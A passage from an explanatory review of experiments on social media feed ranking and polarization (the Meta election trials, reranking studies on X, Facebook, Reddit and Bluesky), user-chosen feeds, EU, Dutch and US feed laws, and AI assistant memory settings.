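One possibility is that the effect exists but is small. The average drop in polarization that Stray and colleagues report, about 0.03 SD, would fall well within the interval from the advertising trial. An effect that small is hard to notice in any individual but may still matter across many people. Allcott and colleagues note that their results are compatible with zero effect on votes, but also with as many as 30 net votes for every $1,000 that campaigns spent on Facebook. They cite an estimate of about six for television. Campaigns could therefore be getting good value from effects too small for a trial of this size to detect.

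Several effects may also have cancelled out. The chronological feed halved incivility, which might reduce hostility, but it also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which might increase it. Guess told Grossmann that many things changed at once and that their net effect was hard to predict. The other trials are easier to interpret in this respect because each removed one kind of content, although the reshare trial removed reliable news along with unreliable news.

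The trials also covered only a few of the ways a feed could differ. None ranked posts by how hostile they were or by whether people wanted to see them. If Meta's ranking and a chronological feed are about equally polarizing, a trial comparing them will find no difference in polarization, even if a third kind of feed would be much better than either. So the results are good evidence against the claim that going back to chronological order would reduce polarization within a few months, but weak evidence about feeds that weren't tested.

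Nearly all of the outcomes measured were also political, and a feed could waste people's time without changing their views of the other party.

The length and timing of the trials may matter even more. Three months is long for an experiment in political communication, but, as Guess acknowledged, Facebook had existed since 2004 and some participants had used it for more than a decade. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such trials to asking long-standing users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would lose little fluency, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. If years of ranked feeds made people more hostile, or led them to follow more partisan accounts, a few months without ranking might not reverse those changes.

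The Meta trials only took ranking away from people who were used to it. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that researchers who later ran an experiment on X suspected this might explain why the trials found little change. They found an effect from switching ranking on but none from switching it off.

The autumn of 2020 was also a difficult time to change people's minds. Most voters had firm opinions of both candidates, and they heard about the election from television, friends and coworkers as well as from their feeds. Allcott and colleagues think advertisements could have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or in a less polarized and less heavily covered election. The same may be true of feeds, but these trials can't show whether it is.

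### When everyone else's feed stays the same

Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, so someone with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through Meta's ranking and passed on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this pushes the estimates toward zero, because the ranking still affected what the treated group saw. To address this problem, companies sometimes randomize whole clusters of connected users in their own product tests, but the election study randomized individuals.

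This objection combines two problems, and the first is less serious than it sounds. Contact with friends who had ordinary feeds could dilute the treatment, but the researchers measured what participants saw, and it differed a great deal. A 70% cut in untrustworthy content is a large change even if friends' behaviour shaped the remainder. The trials are therefore reasonable evidence of what happens to a person who sees much less of such content.

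The second problem is that effects on individuals may not scale up to a whole society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment that showed some US users a message about voting, including how many others had voted. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and its influence on the friends of those users produced another 280,000, so the total was more than five times the direct effect. If hostility spreads in a similar way, a trial that changes a few thousand scattered feeds will miss most of the effect.

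There is some evidence that ranking has effects at this larger scale. Another part of the election study, which Iyer also describes, followed the political news available to 208 million US Facebook users. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and less again in what they clicked on or shared. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of who retweeted whom to simulate a chronological feed for everyone. The simulated debate became consistently less segregated, but the change was visible only across the network as a whole. However, the simulation depends on assumptions about how people would behave, and less segregation would not necessarily make people less hostile.

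Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, thinks the largest effects are on the people who produce content. They watch which posts do well and make more like them, because they crave the attention or because their income depends on it. Guess made a related point about politicians and journalists, whose behaviour the trials did not examine.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials of individuals to generally underestimate effects, but they accept that feedback between people can also dampen an effect or even reverse it, so they don't claim that the true effects must be large. Anyone who believes that ranking has seriously damaged politics therefore still needs evidence, because the limits of these trials don't provide any.

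## The case for letting users choose

The trials on Facebook and Instagram measured average effects, which can be zero even if some people gain from a ranked feed and others lose. People who favour user choice argue that if a feed suits one person but annoys another, a company should offer several feeds and let each person pick.

### Who knows what a user wants

People open the same app for different reasons. One Bluesky user, interviewed for a study described below, enjoyed a person's posts about academic work but had no interest in their many posts about football. Another follower might want only the football. No single ranking suits both, and a company that watches their clicks can only guess what each one wants. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

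The argument applies to well-meaning designers as much as to greedy ones. Milli and colleagues found that people wanted fewer posts from their political opponents. A designer who either overrides that wish or builds it into everybody's feed makes a political judgment on behalf of millions of people. The designer can avoid making that judgment by letting users set their own feeds.

Letting users choose a feed also offers a way around the conflict between impulse and reflection in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A person who picks a feed in a settings menu decides before starting to scroll, when the reflective system 2 is more likely to guide the choice. The platform then has less need to infer the person's values from behaviour.

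The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) treats users' freedom to gather information as a fundamental right and part of freedom of expression. On this view, people are entitled to control their feeds even if it doesn't make them happier, so a trial that found no effect on mood would not count against giving them control.

The argument for letting users choose is weaker when one person's choice affects others. Someone may happily choose a feed full of attacks on the opposing party and then be ruder to colleagues who vote for that party. The argument also requires settings that people can find, understand and keep. Even when such settings exist, people may not use them or benefit from them.

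### What people say they prefer

In a 2026 survey, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Imposing either kind of feed on everyone would therefore go against the stated preference of a large group.

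The reason heavy users differ is less clear. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the polling, suggests that they adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. They may also have become heavy users because ranking suited them from the start. Age could also explain some of the difference between heavy and light users. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 1,156 adults, 43% of people under 30 said they spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13% of older adults. The younger group preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while the older group preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%.

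People who say in a survey that they prefer chronological order are responding to a description of a feed. When Milli and colleagues showed people actual tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranked ones. Many people also seem happy with both orders. In an earlier YouGov poll, 76% thought it a good idea for platforms to show posts chronologically and 48% thought the same of algorithmic order. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have approved of both. Letting these people switch between the two would probably serve them better than a permanent decision either way.

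### Putting a feed into words

A switch between two feeds gives users only a crude way to express what they want. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets Bluesky users say in ordinary language what they want from their feed. One participant asked for new research on quantum computing, developments in machine learning, and politics with a focus on Europe.

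OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the description into a list of suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both. The software then collects posts from those sources, initially up to 100 from each over the previous 96 hours. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instructions, and the software drops any that score 0. It ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three rankings using weights from a preset the user picks, such as "Focused" or "Trending". The software looks for new posts every 30 minutes.

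This removes predictions about what the user will click, but not engagement altogether. Bonsai calculates a post's popularity from other people's reactions:

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

Even in a system built for user choice, designers make some of the value judgments. Although users can set how much popularity matters, the researchers decided that a reply counts twice as much as a like.

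Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. On 15 of the feeds they asked to filter something out, from American news to "outrage-farming content". The filtering worked reasonably well. When annotators compared posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' instructions, they rated 70% of the posts as relevant and judged that Bonsai should have excluded 7%.

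Participants liked finding accounts they would not otherwise have found, and some felt freer in how they behaved. One said that with Bonsai a like or a reply no longer had to mean "I want to see this more". On an engagement-ranked feed, people who know that their replies affect what they see may avoid replying to a post they disagree with, in case they are shown more like it.

The effort put some people off. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five made minimal edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. For the other six, the first feed fell short, and they either gave up on it or built a different one. One had asked for accounts followed by people they followed, which the tool could not find. Those who had built custom feeds before were more willing to keep adjusting.

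Some preferences were also hard to write down. One person struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to type this when other people had to live through it. A third disliked writing rules that would create an echo chamber, but admitted that their ordinary behaviour already did. Because embarrassment and guilt can distort what people write, these cases make it harder to treat written instructions as true preferences and clicks as mere impulse. Several participants wanted to combine the two, for example by marking posts they liked instead of describing them.

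The study had no control group and did not test whether anyone's wellbeing improved. El Malki and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to users in general. If many interested volunteers, mostly academics, found the work excessive, most people would presumably do less of it.

### What the law requires

The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer everyone an alternative. New York and California instead restrict personalised feeds for children.

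| Law | Whom it protects | Opt-out or new default? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | All users of very large platforms and search engines | Opt-out: the profiled feed can remain the default | In force |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Users under 18 | New default: no "addictive feed" unless a parent consents | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
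| California SB 976 | Users under 18 | New default: no "addictive feed" unless a parent consents | Applies to users known to be minors; broader from 2027 |

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires an option without profiling for each of a platform's recommender systems. That option doesn't have to be chronological, so a list of the posts most popular with everyone could qualify. Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the bill, wanted personalised recommendations to be off unless people asked for them. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) reports that this proposal failed and that the opt-out replaced it.

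The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, calls for platforms to present profiled and non-profiled feeds equally, without nudging people toward the profiled one (EDPB (2025)). Its guidelines also call for platforms to limit the personal data they collect while the non-profiled feed is active. Without that limit, a company could keep building a profile of someone who had switched to the non-profiled feed, and use it if they switched back.

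#### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram already offered feeds without profiling when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court. The group complained that users had trouble finding the option and could not make it permanent. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, reports that the District Court of Amsterdam found on 2 October 2025 that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to preserve users' choice. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) connects the ruling to "choice fatigue", the weariness from having to make the same decision repeatedly.

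The court ordered Meta to keep the setting when a user closes the app or moves to another section, and to make it easy to reach from the home page and from Reels, the short-video section. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, up to €5 million. The appeal court later suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March.

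On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days, too soon to put much pressure on the company. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. By then Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the law, but only for this appeal. These were preliminary proceedings, and Meta intends to contest the finding in a full case.

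Bits of Freedom did not win some points that affect how usable the choice is. It argued that the small downward arrow beside the "For You" label made the other feed too hard to find, but the judges thought most people would recognise a dropdown menu. It also complained that people who left the profiled feed lost some of the app's functions, which the judges did not consider because the group had not attached a claim to it. A company can therefore obey the order while its alternative feed remains less useful than the profiled one. Under the order, Dutch users who do nothing still get the profiled feed.

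#### Feeds for minors in New York and California

Section 1501 of New York's General Business Law bars companies from providing an "addictive feed" unless they have used reasonable methods to determine that the user is not a minor, or have a parent's verified consent (New York State Senate, *Prohibition of addictive feeds*). Adults whose age a company can't establish therefore get the restricted feed too. The state attorney general released the final rules on 28 July 2026 (Inside Privacy, *New York publishes final SAFE for Kids Act rules*). The law covers services that get at least 20% of their user traffic interactions from personalised feeds, according to Crowell's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026).

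In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law take effect while a technology trade association's lawsuit against it continued, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). For now, a company must apply the restrictions only when it actually knows that a user is a minor. From 2027, they will apply to every user the company has not determined to be an adult, according to Project DISCO, an industry site. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose* describes a further provision that lets parents set a child's default feed to one that uses no information about the child except age.

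Neither law lets young users decide, so the autonomy argument supports the laws only if parents know their children better than a company does. NetChoice, the trade group behind the California lawsuit, also objects to New York's rules. In *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, its vice president Amy Bos argues that the state "doesn't need to replace parents". This is an odd description, since parents can waive the rule, although they must now act to get a feed their child could previously have had without them.

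### Choosing what an assistant remembers

These laws give people little control over an assistant's memory. The New York and California definitions cover feeds of user posts, not an assistant's answers. Article 38 covers recommender systems, and it is doubtful whether an assistant's notes about a user count as one. Apart from general privacy law, people mostly depend on the settings that companies choose to provide.

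A memory setting is also harder to understand than a feed setting. A person who turns memory off may expect the assistant to stop using its notes, stop making new ones and delete those it has, but a company can offer any one of these without the others.

The main assistants handled memory differently in 2025, and their companies often revise these settings. ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories that users could read and delete one by one, and it could also draw on past conversations. Deleting a conversation did not delete memories saved from it, so users had to delete both to remove a detail fully. Google turned on Gemini's use of past chats by default that August. Anthropic let users read and edit a summary of what Claude had retained. Meta AI let users delete remembered details, but this did not remove the information it could use from their Facebook and Instagram accounts.

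ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also had temporary or incognito chats, which stayed out of memory. These gave people something like the freedom the Bonsai participant valued, to say a thing once without changing what they saw later. But users had to think to open one before they started typing, and people often don't know at the start how personal a conversation will become.

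## Does ranking different content reduce hostility, and at what cost in time?

Being able to choose a feed helps people only if some feeds are better than others. None of the Meta trials ranked posts by hostility. Three teams have since tried something closer to that, all during the 2024 US election campaign, and found small effects on hostility. They also recorded how people's use and enjoyment of the service changed, which a company would want to know before adopting their approach.

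### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, around the time of the assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. (*Science* published the final version in November 2025.) A browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a language model, which identified the political posts and gave each one point for every one of eight features it contained: animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and a biased reading of politicised facts. Posts with four or more points counted as hostile. The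 University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) cites calls to jail the other party's supporters as an example of the content the tool looked for.

The 1,256 participants each took part in one of two experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved every hostile post far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the participant's own political side, taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone saw an ordinary feed for three days, and the treated groups then saw an altered one for seven.

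The researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. On average, 32% of the posts these people saw were political and 10.6% were hostile, so there was plenty of hostile content to rerank. The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% relative to its control group, and the second raised it by 23%.

| Outcome (each on a scale from 0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
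|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, in a survey afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the size of the effect on warmth is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the one beside it from −4.79 to −0.17. The stronger evidence is that two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said afterwards that they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

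A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, perhaps because the inserted posts scored higher on the hostility scale and were more potent. Chance could also explain the similar effects. If the effect were proportional to exposure, a 23% increase would have cooled people's feelings by about half a degree, which is well within the interval for that experiment.

The emotional effects were brief. A less hostile feed made people less angry and sad while they read it, but no calmer or more excited. Afterwards, researchers found no significant differences in the emotions participants reported feeling on social media over the past week. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is also unknown whether the change in warmth lasted.

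The two versions of the paper seem to differ on whether less hostile feeds reduced time spent on X. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time participants spent on their X feed, which averaged 44 minutes a day, or in visits, posts, replies, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that in the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. The most likely explanation is that time on X fell modestly, by an amount close to the smallest change a study of this size can detect.

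One exploratory finding suggests that a platform could keep the loss small by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues only moved hostile posts down, so they did not test this replacement.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for much longer, and on Facebook and Reddit as well as X. Other researchers proposed ranking algorithms, or "rankers", in a competition judged by a panel. Three rankers came from the competition, and the organisers chose two more. About 2,700 participants kept the platforms' own ranking, and between 1,300 and 1,450 were assigned to each ranker.

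Two of the rankers only reorder posts and comments. *Uprank Bridging* uses classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to estimate how far a text shows reasoning, a personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It averages the six scores and puts the highest first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

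Divisive persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. Toxicity is the average of the scores for general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. For example, a moving personal story that blames the other party for everything might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, while a polite question might score 0.3 for bridging and zero on the other two measures. The first ranker gives the story 0.5 and the question 0.3, so it places the story higher. The second gives the story 0.1 and the question 0.3, so it places the question higher. Each ranker moved the average item by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

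The other three bring in posts from outside the person's feed. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified as ideologically surprising, such as news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. It also uses posts in which a source the reader usually agrees with expresses a view the reader doesn't share, or the reverse. *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that a smaller model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable and engaging. *Add News* adds stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum without removing any posts. The stories match topics already in the person's feed and make up at most 15% of what they see.

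Asterisks in the table mark results significant at the 5% level. User experience combines answers about whether, on each platform, people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
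|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

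Polarization fell by 0.027 SD on average, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. On the thermometer questions alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, with an interval from a narrowing of 3 degrees to a very slight widening. The paper's abstract gives the 1.5-degree figure but omits that it is significant only at the 10% level.

Polarization can also fall without an equal fall in hostility. About half of the change here came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. The other half came from greater warmth toward the other party, which is too small to distinguish from zero by itself. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change detectably, though people became slightly more trusting of others in general.

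All five rankers reduced polarization in the estimates, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many different algorithms might work. But the rankers share one control group, so if that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five would appear to reduce polarization. The researchers also named ten primary outcomes in advance, and the polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, whereas a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005. The effect is probably real, because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar with other participants and another method, but this experiment alone would be weak evidence.

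There is less evidence that the rankers work equally well across platforms. Among participants who had not used X before the rankers started, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 SD and not statistically significant. The small estimate could be due to chance, or the changes on X could have produced most of the overall reduction in polarization.

### Time, enjoyment and wellbeing

On the computers that the extension covered, participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, so a drop of 0.37 minutes a day was about 7% of their time there. Time on Reddit fell by about 11%, while time on X rose by about 11%. A company would notice a change of that size if it also appeared on phones.

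The reported average for time is also questionable, because the figures for all five rankers match the separate figures for the two bridging rankers to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, although *Diverse Approval* had nearly the opposite pattern. This is probably because the statistical model compares people whose treatment began on the same date, and the control group's dates line up with those of the bridging rankers, which started a month before the others. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X, which makes the gain on X less than half the reported one.

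Stray and colleagues conclude that companies can't assume their ranking already offers the best available combination of profit and social benefit. The results on X support this, since at least one ranker there reduced polarization and increased time spent. But nobody knows why time spent rose on X and fell on Facebook and Reddit, as the team acknowledges in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by about 17%, so X's users don't simply want more civil politics. The extra time on X also may not have benefited users, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows.

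User-reported experience fell by 0.038 SD, a tiny drop but statistically more certain than the fall in polarization. It was largest for *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. The team suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, and that they couldn't refine the rankers with users, as a company would. They also point out that these two rankers showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, but so did *Diverse Approval*, which had no detectable effect on user experience.

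*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the best of the five rankers because it reduced polarization without a measurable loss of enjoyment, but the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart reliably.

Wellbeing did not change. Participants rated how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, and the groups differed by −0.003 SD, with an interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. That rules out all but very small effects. The researchers also asked people, within the feed, whether reading it was making them angry, sad or disgusted. Piccardi and colleagues had found a difference on such questions. This study did not, but its result is based on only 2,297 answers.

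### Two and a half years of polarization

Both teams compare their results with the growth of polarization in the United States. Stray and colleagues put that growth at about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so their 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of it. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11 degrees with three years of growth.

These comparisons are less precise than they sound. Dividing the interval around the 1.5-degree estimate by 0.6 degrees a year gives a range of zero to five years. The result also depends on the measure. At the rate Allcott and colleagues cite, 0.021 SD a year, the 0.042 SD narrowing of the thermometer gap equals two years of change, but the 0.027 SD fall in the full polarization index, the preregistered outcome, equals only 1.3.

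The two experiments also measured different things. Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party, while Piccardi's 2.1 is a change in warmth toward the other party only. Stray and colleagues compare the two figures as if both measured the gap. The data released with the final Piccardi paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), include participants' feelings toward their own party before the experiment but not after it, so nobody can calculate how the gap changed.

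Even a precise number of years could mislead, because polarization grows slowly. At 0.6 degrees a year, it rose by 24 degrees over the four decades. A fall of 1.5 degrees is about 6% of that rise and less than 4% of the 40-degree gap among the participants themselves. A platform that adopted one of these rankers would get this reduction once, and if the national trend continued, polarization would return to its old level in two and a half years.

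The rankers have an advantage over most other remedies because a ranking can stay in place indefinitely and reach everyone. Stray and colleagues cite a review of efforts to reduce partisan animosity, mostly one-off exercises, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees but raised doubts about how long it lasts and how many people it could reach. They also describe the rankers' effects as "potentially compounding" in their summary, but the experiment provides no evidence of that.

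### Dropout and desktop computers

Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to get their 9,386 participants. Many people who installed the extension removed it within a week, but these removals can't have biased the comparison between feeds, because nobody's feed changed until at least 14 days after they signed up.

Later dropout is more of a concern, because only 53% of participants answered a follow-up survey. Response rates in the treated and control groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Suppose that 3% of those who answered in the treated group were people whose polarization had dropped by one standard deviation for some unrelated reason, and that all such people in the control group had dropped out. That alone would produce a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers checked whether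 traits such as income, party and initial polarization predicted dropout differently in the two groups, and found no sign of it. But they couldn't check traits they hadn't measured, so with an effect this small, some doubt remains.

The experiment's six months also include the time before the feeds changed. The bridging rankers started on 6 September 2024 and the others in October, and the last survey took place in mid-January. By then, people had used the altered feeds for three to four months, about as long as the Meta trials lasted.

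The restriction to desktop computers probably made the effects smaller. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites through the extension, but half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what they saw was unaltered. The full effect could be several times larger, but it can't be estimated by multiplying by ten, the approximate ratio of those two times, because the 90 minutes include other services and the first few changes to a feed may provide most of the benefit.

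Piccardi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what a stronger intervention does. They told participants to use X only through a web browser, so the browser extension covered nearly all of their use. The extension removed most of the hostile posts, but after a week, warmth toward the other party had risen by only about two degrees. The effect might be larger in a longer trial.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

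In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used Bluesky because they could build the feeds themselves there, without browser extensions. They randomly assigned 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the election. One feed was chronological, and another imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the small number of extreme users who post a disproportionate share of toxic content.

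The team also analysed about 20 million Bluesky posts to measure what people were saying before any ranking. Nearly a quarter contained political language and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% over the chronological feed before the election, and by nearly 80% after it.

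People with the engagement feed came to think that others in their network disliked the opposing party more, particularly after the election. They were also worse at judging what their network thought of toxic posts. The two university accounts contradict each other on the direction of this error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how *inappropriate* others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight says they underestimated how *acceptable* others found them. The second version is more likely to be right, because both accounts treat the result as unexpected and only that version fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often start fights, and people who see the fights conclude that their network disapproves.

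These are changes in what people believed about others. Someone can come to think their network hates the other party without hating it more themselves, so this experiment is weaker evidence about hostility than Piccardi and colleagues' thermometer. Participants with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly differently on Bluesky, and according to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or highly emotional political content.

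The third feed reduced toxic content and outrage compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Stray and colleagues' rankers, by contrast, made the experience slightly worse. This may be because Brady and colleagues changed how much users saw of each account without adding news or surprising opinions that users hadn't asked for. Bluesky's users also lean left and may have been especially tired of political fights after that election.

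The sources also disagree about how the third feed worked. Northwestern University says the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight says it did not moderate content and only reduced the influence of the loudest accounts. If Kellogg Insight is right, a company that doesn't want to judge what its users say could reduce toxicity just by limiting how much of the feed a few people can fill.

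### Why the Meta trials found no change

The results of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X and Meta's trial of a chronological feed are easier to reconcile than an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests. The expert thinks the experiment directly challenges the trial, but the two teams changed different things. Martin Saveski, who helped lead the X experiment, says that earlier studies changed platform features or demoted whole groups of users, while his team moved only content likely to polarize. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may offset each other.

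The platforms also differ, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched people between the ranked and chronological feeds on X itself, and affective polarization did not change then either.

A narrowly targeted change to the feed can still fail if it removes the wrong content. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' cut in untrustworthy content was also narrow, but it had no measurable effect. False claims differ from hostile ones, and there was also less to remove. Political news made up only about 6% of the Facebook feed in the Meta trials, whereas 32% of posts in Piccardi and colleagues' sample were political, and about a third of those were hostile.

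*Add News* doesn't fit this account well. It removed no hostile posts and added political news, yet its estimated effect on polarization was the largest of the five. Perhaps balanced news diluted the rest of the feed, or perhaps the estimate was that large by chance. Participants did not become measurably better informed, so learning more about politics probably doesn't explain the effect.

The comparison suggests that a trial that only turns an assistant's memory on or off could show no average effect even if one use of memory is harmful. Researchers would learn more by changing that use and keeping the rest of the memory the same.

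### What people post when the ranking changes

All three teams changed what people read without giving anyone a reason to write differently. Changing the ranking across a whole platform would give writers that reason. Suppose a politician's insulting posts usually reach 50,000 people and her measured ones reach 20,000. If the platform reversed those numbers, she would soon notice and might drop the insults, and then even people with chronological feeds would see fewer of them. But when an experiment changes the feeds of 7,000 people across three huge platforms, her insults still reach about 50,000 people, so she keeps posting them.

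Munger's view of ranking depends on this mechanism, and Stray and colleagues hope it will add to the effect of their rankers. They also expect readers to spread the effect to others, since less polarized people tend to like and share less polarizing posts.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust what they post to what they see and how others react. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies on a simulated platform, with 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moralising and emotional political content. Those who overestimated this also intended to post more such content. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* describes research on Reddit in which downvotes led users to moderate their tone, while positive feedback had no equivalent effect.

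In Brady and colleagues' field experiment, however, eight weeks of engagement ranking did not change what participants posted. The experiment changed only what participants read, and their own posts had the same audience as before. A small minority of users writes most of the extreme content, and a sample of 2,000 ordinary users would include few of them. The result is reasonable evidence that reading more outrage does not quickly make most people post more of it, but we can infer little from it about what the most prolific posters would do if their outrage stopped reaching an audience.

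Writers also may not respond in the way the researchers hope. Those who depend on attention would learn what the new ranking rewards, as they did with the old one. *Uprank Bridging* rewards personal stories and a respectful tone, and a writer can use both to spread a false rumour about the other party. Other writers might move to a platform that still rewards insults. The effect of a platform-wide change could therefore be larger or smaller than the fall of 0.03 SD in the trials.

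Testing this would require an experiment on writers, such as changing how many people see posts from randomly chosen accounts and recording what those accounts post next. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, which will let people on Bluesky and related apps use rankers of this kind. GreenEarth will show whether people choose such feeds, but writers will have little reason to change what they post until a large part of their audience uses one.

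A trial that changes how an assistant answers changes the supply of content for its participants immediately, because thousands of authors don't have to adapt first. People also pass an assistant's advice on to friends, which a trial of individuals would miss. But such a trial should still come closer to the full effect of a change than a feed experiment of the same size.

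## Does a changed feed, or time away from it, make people feel better?

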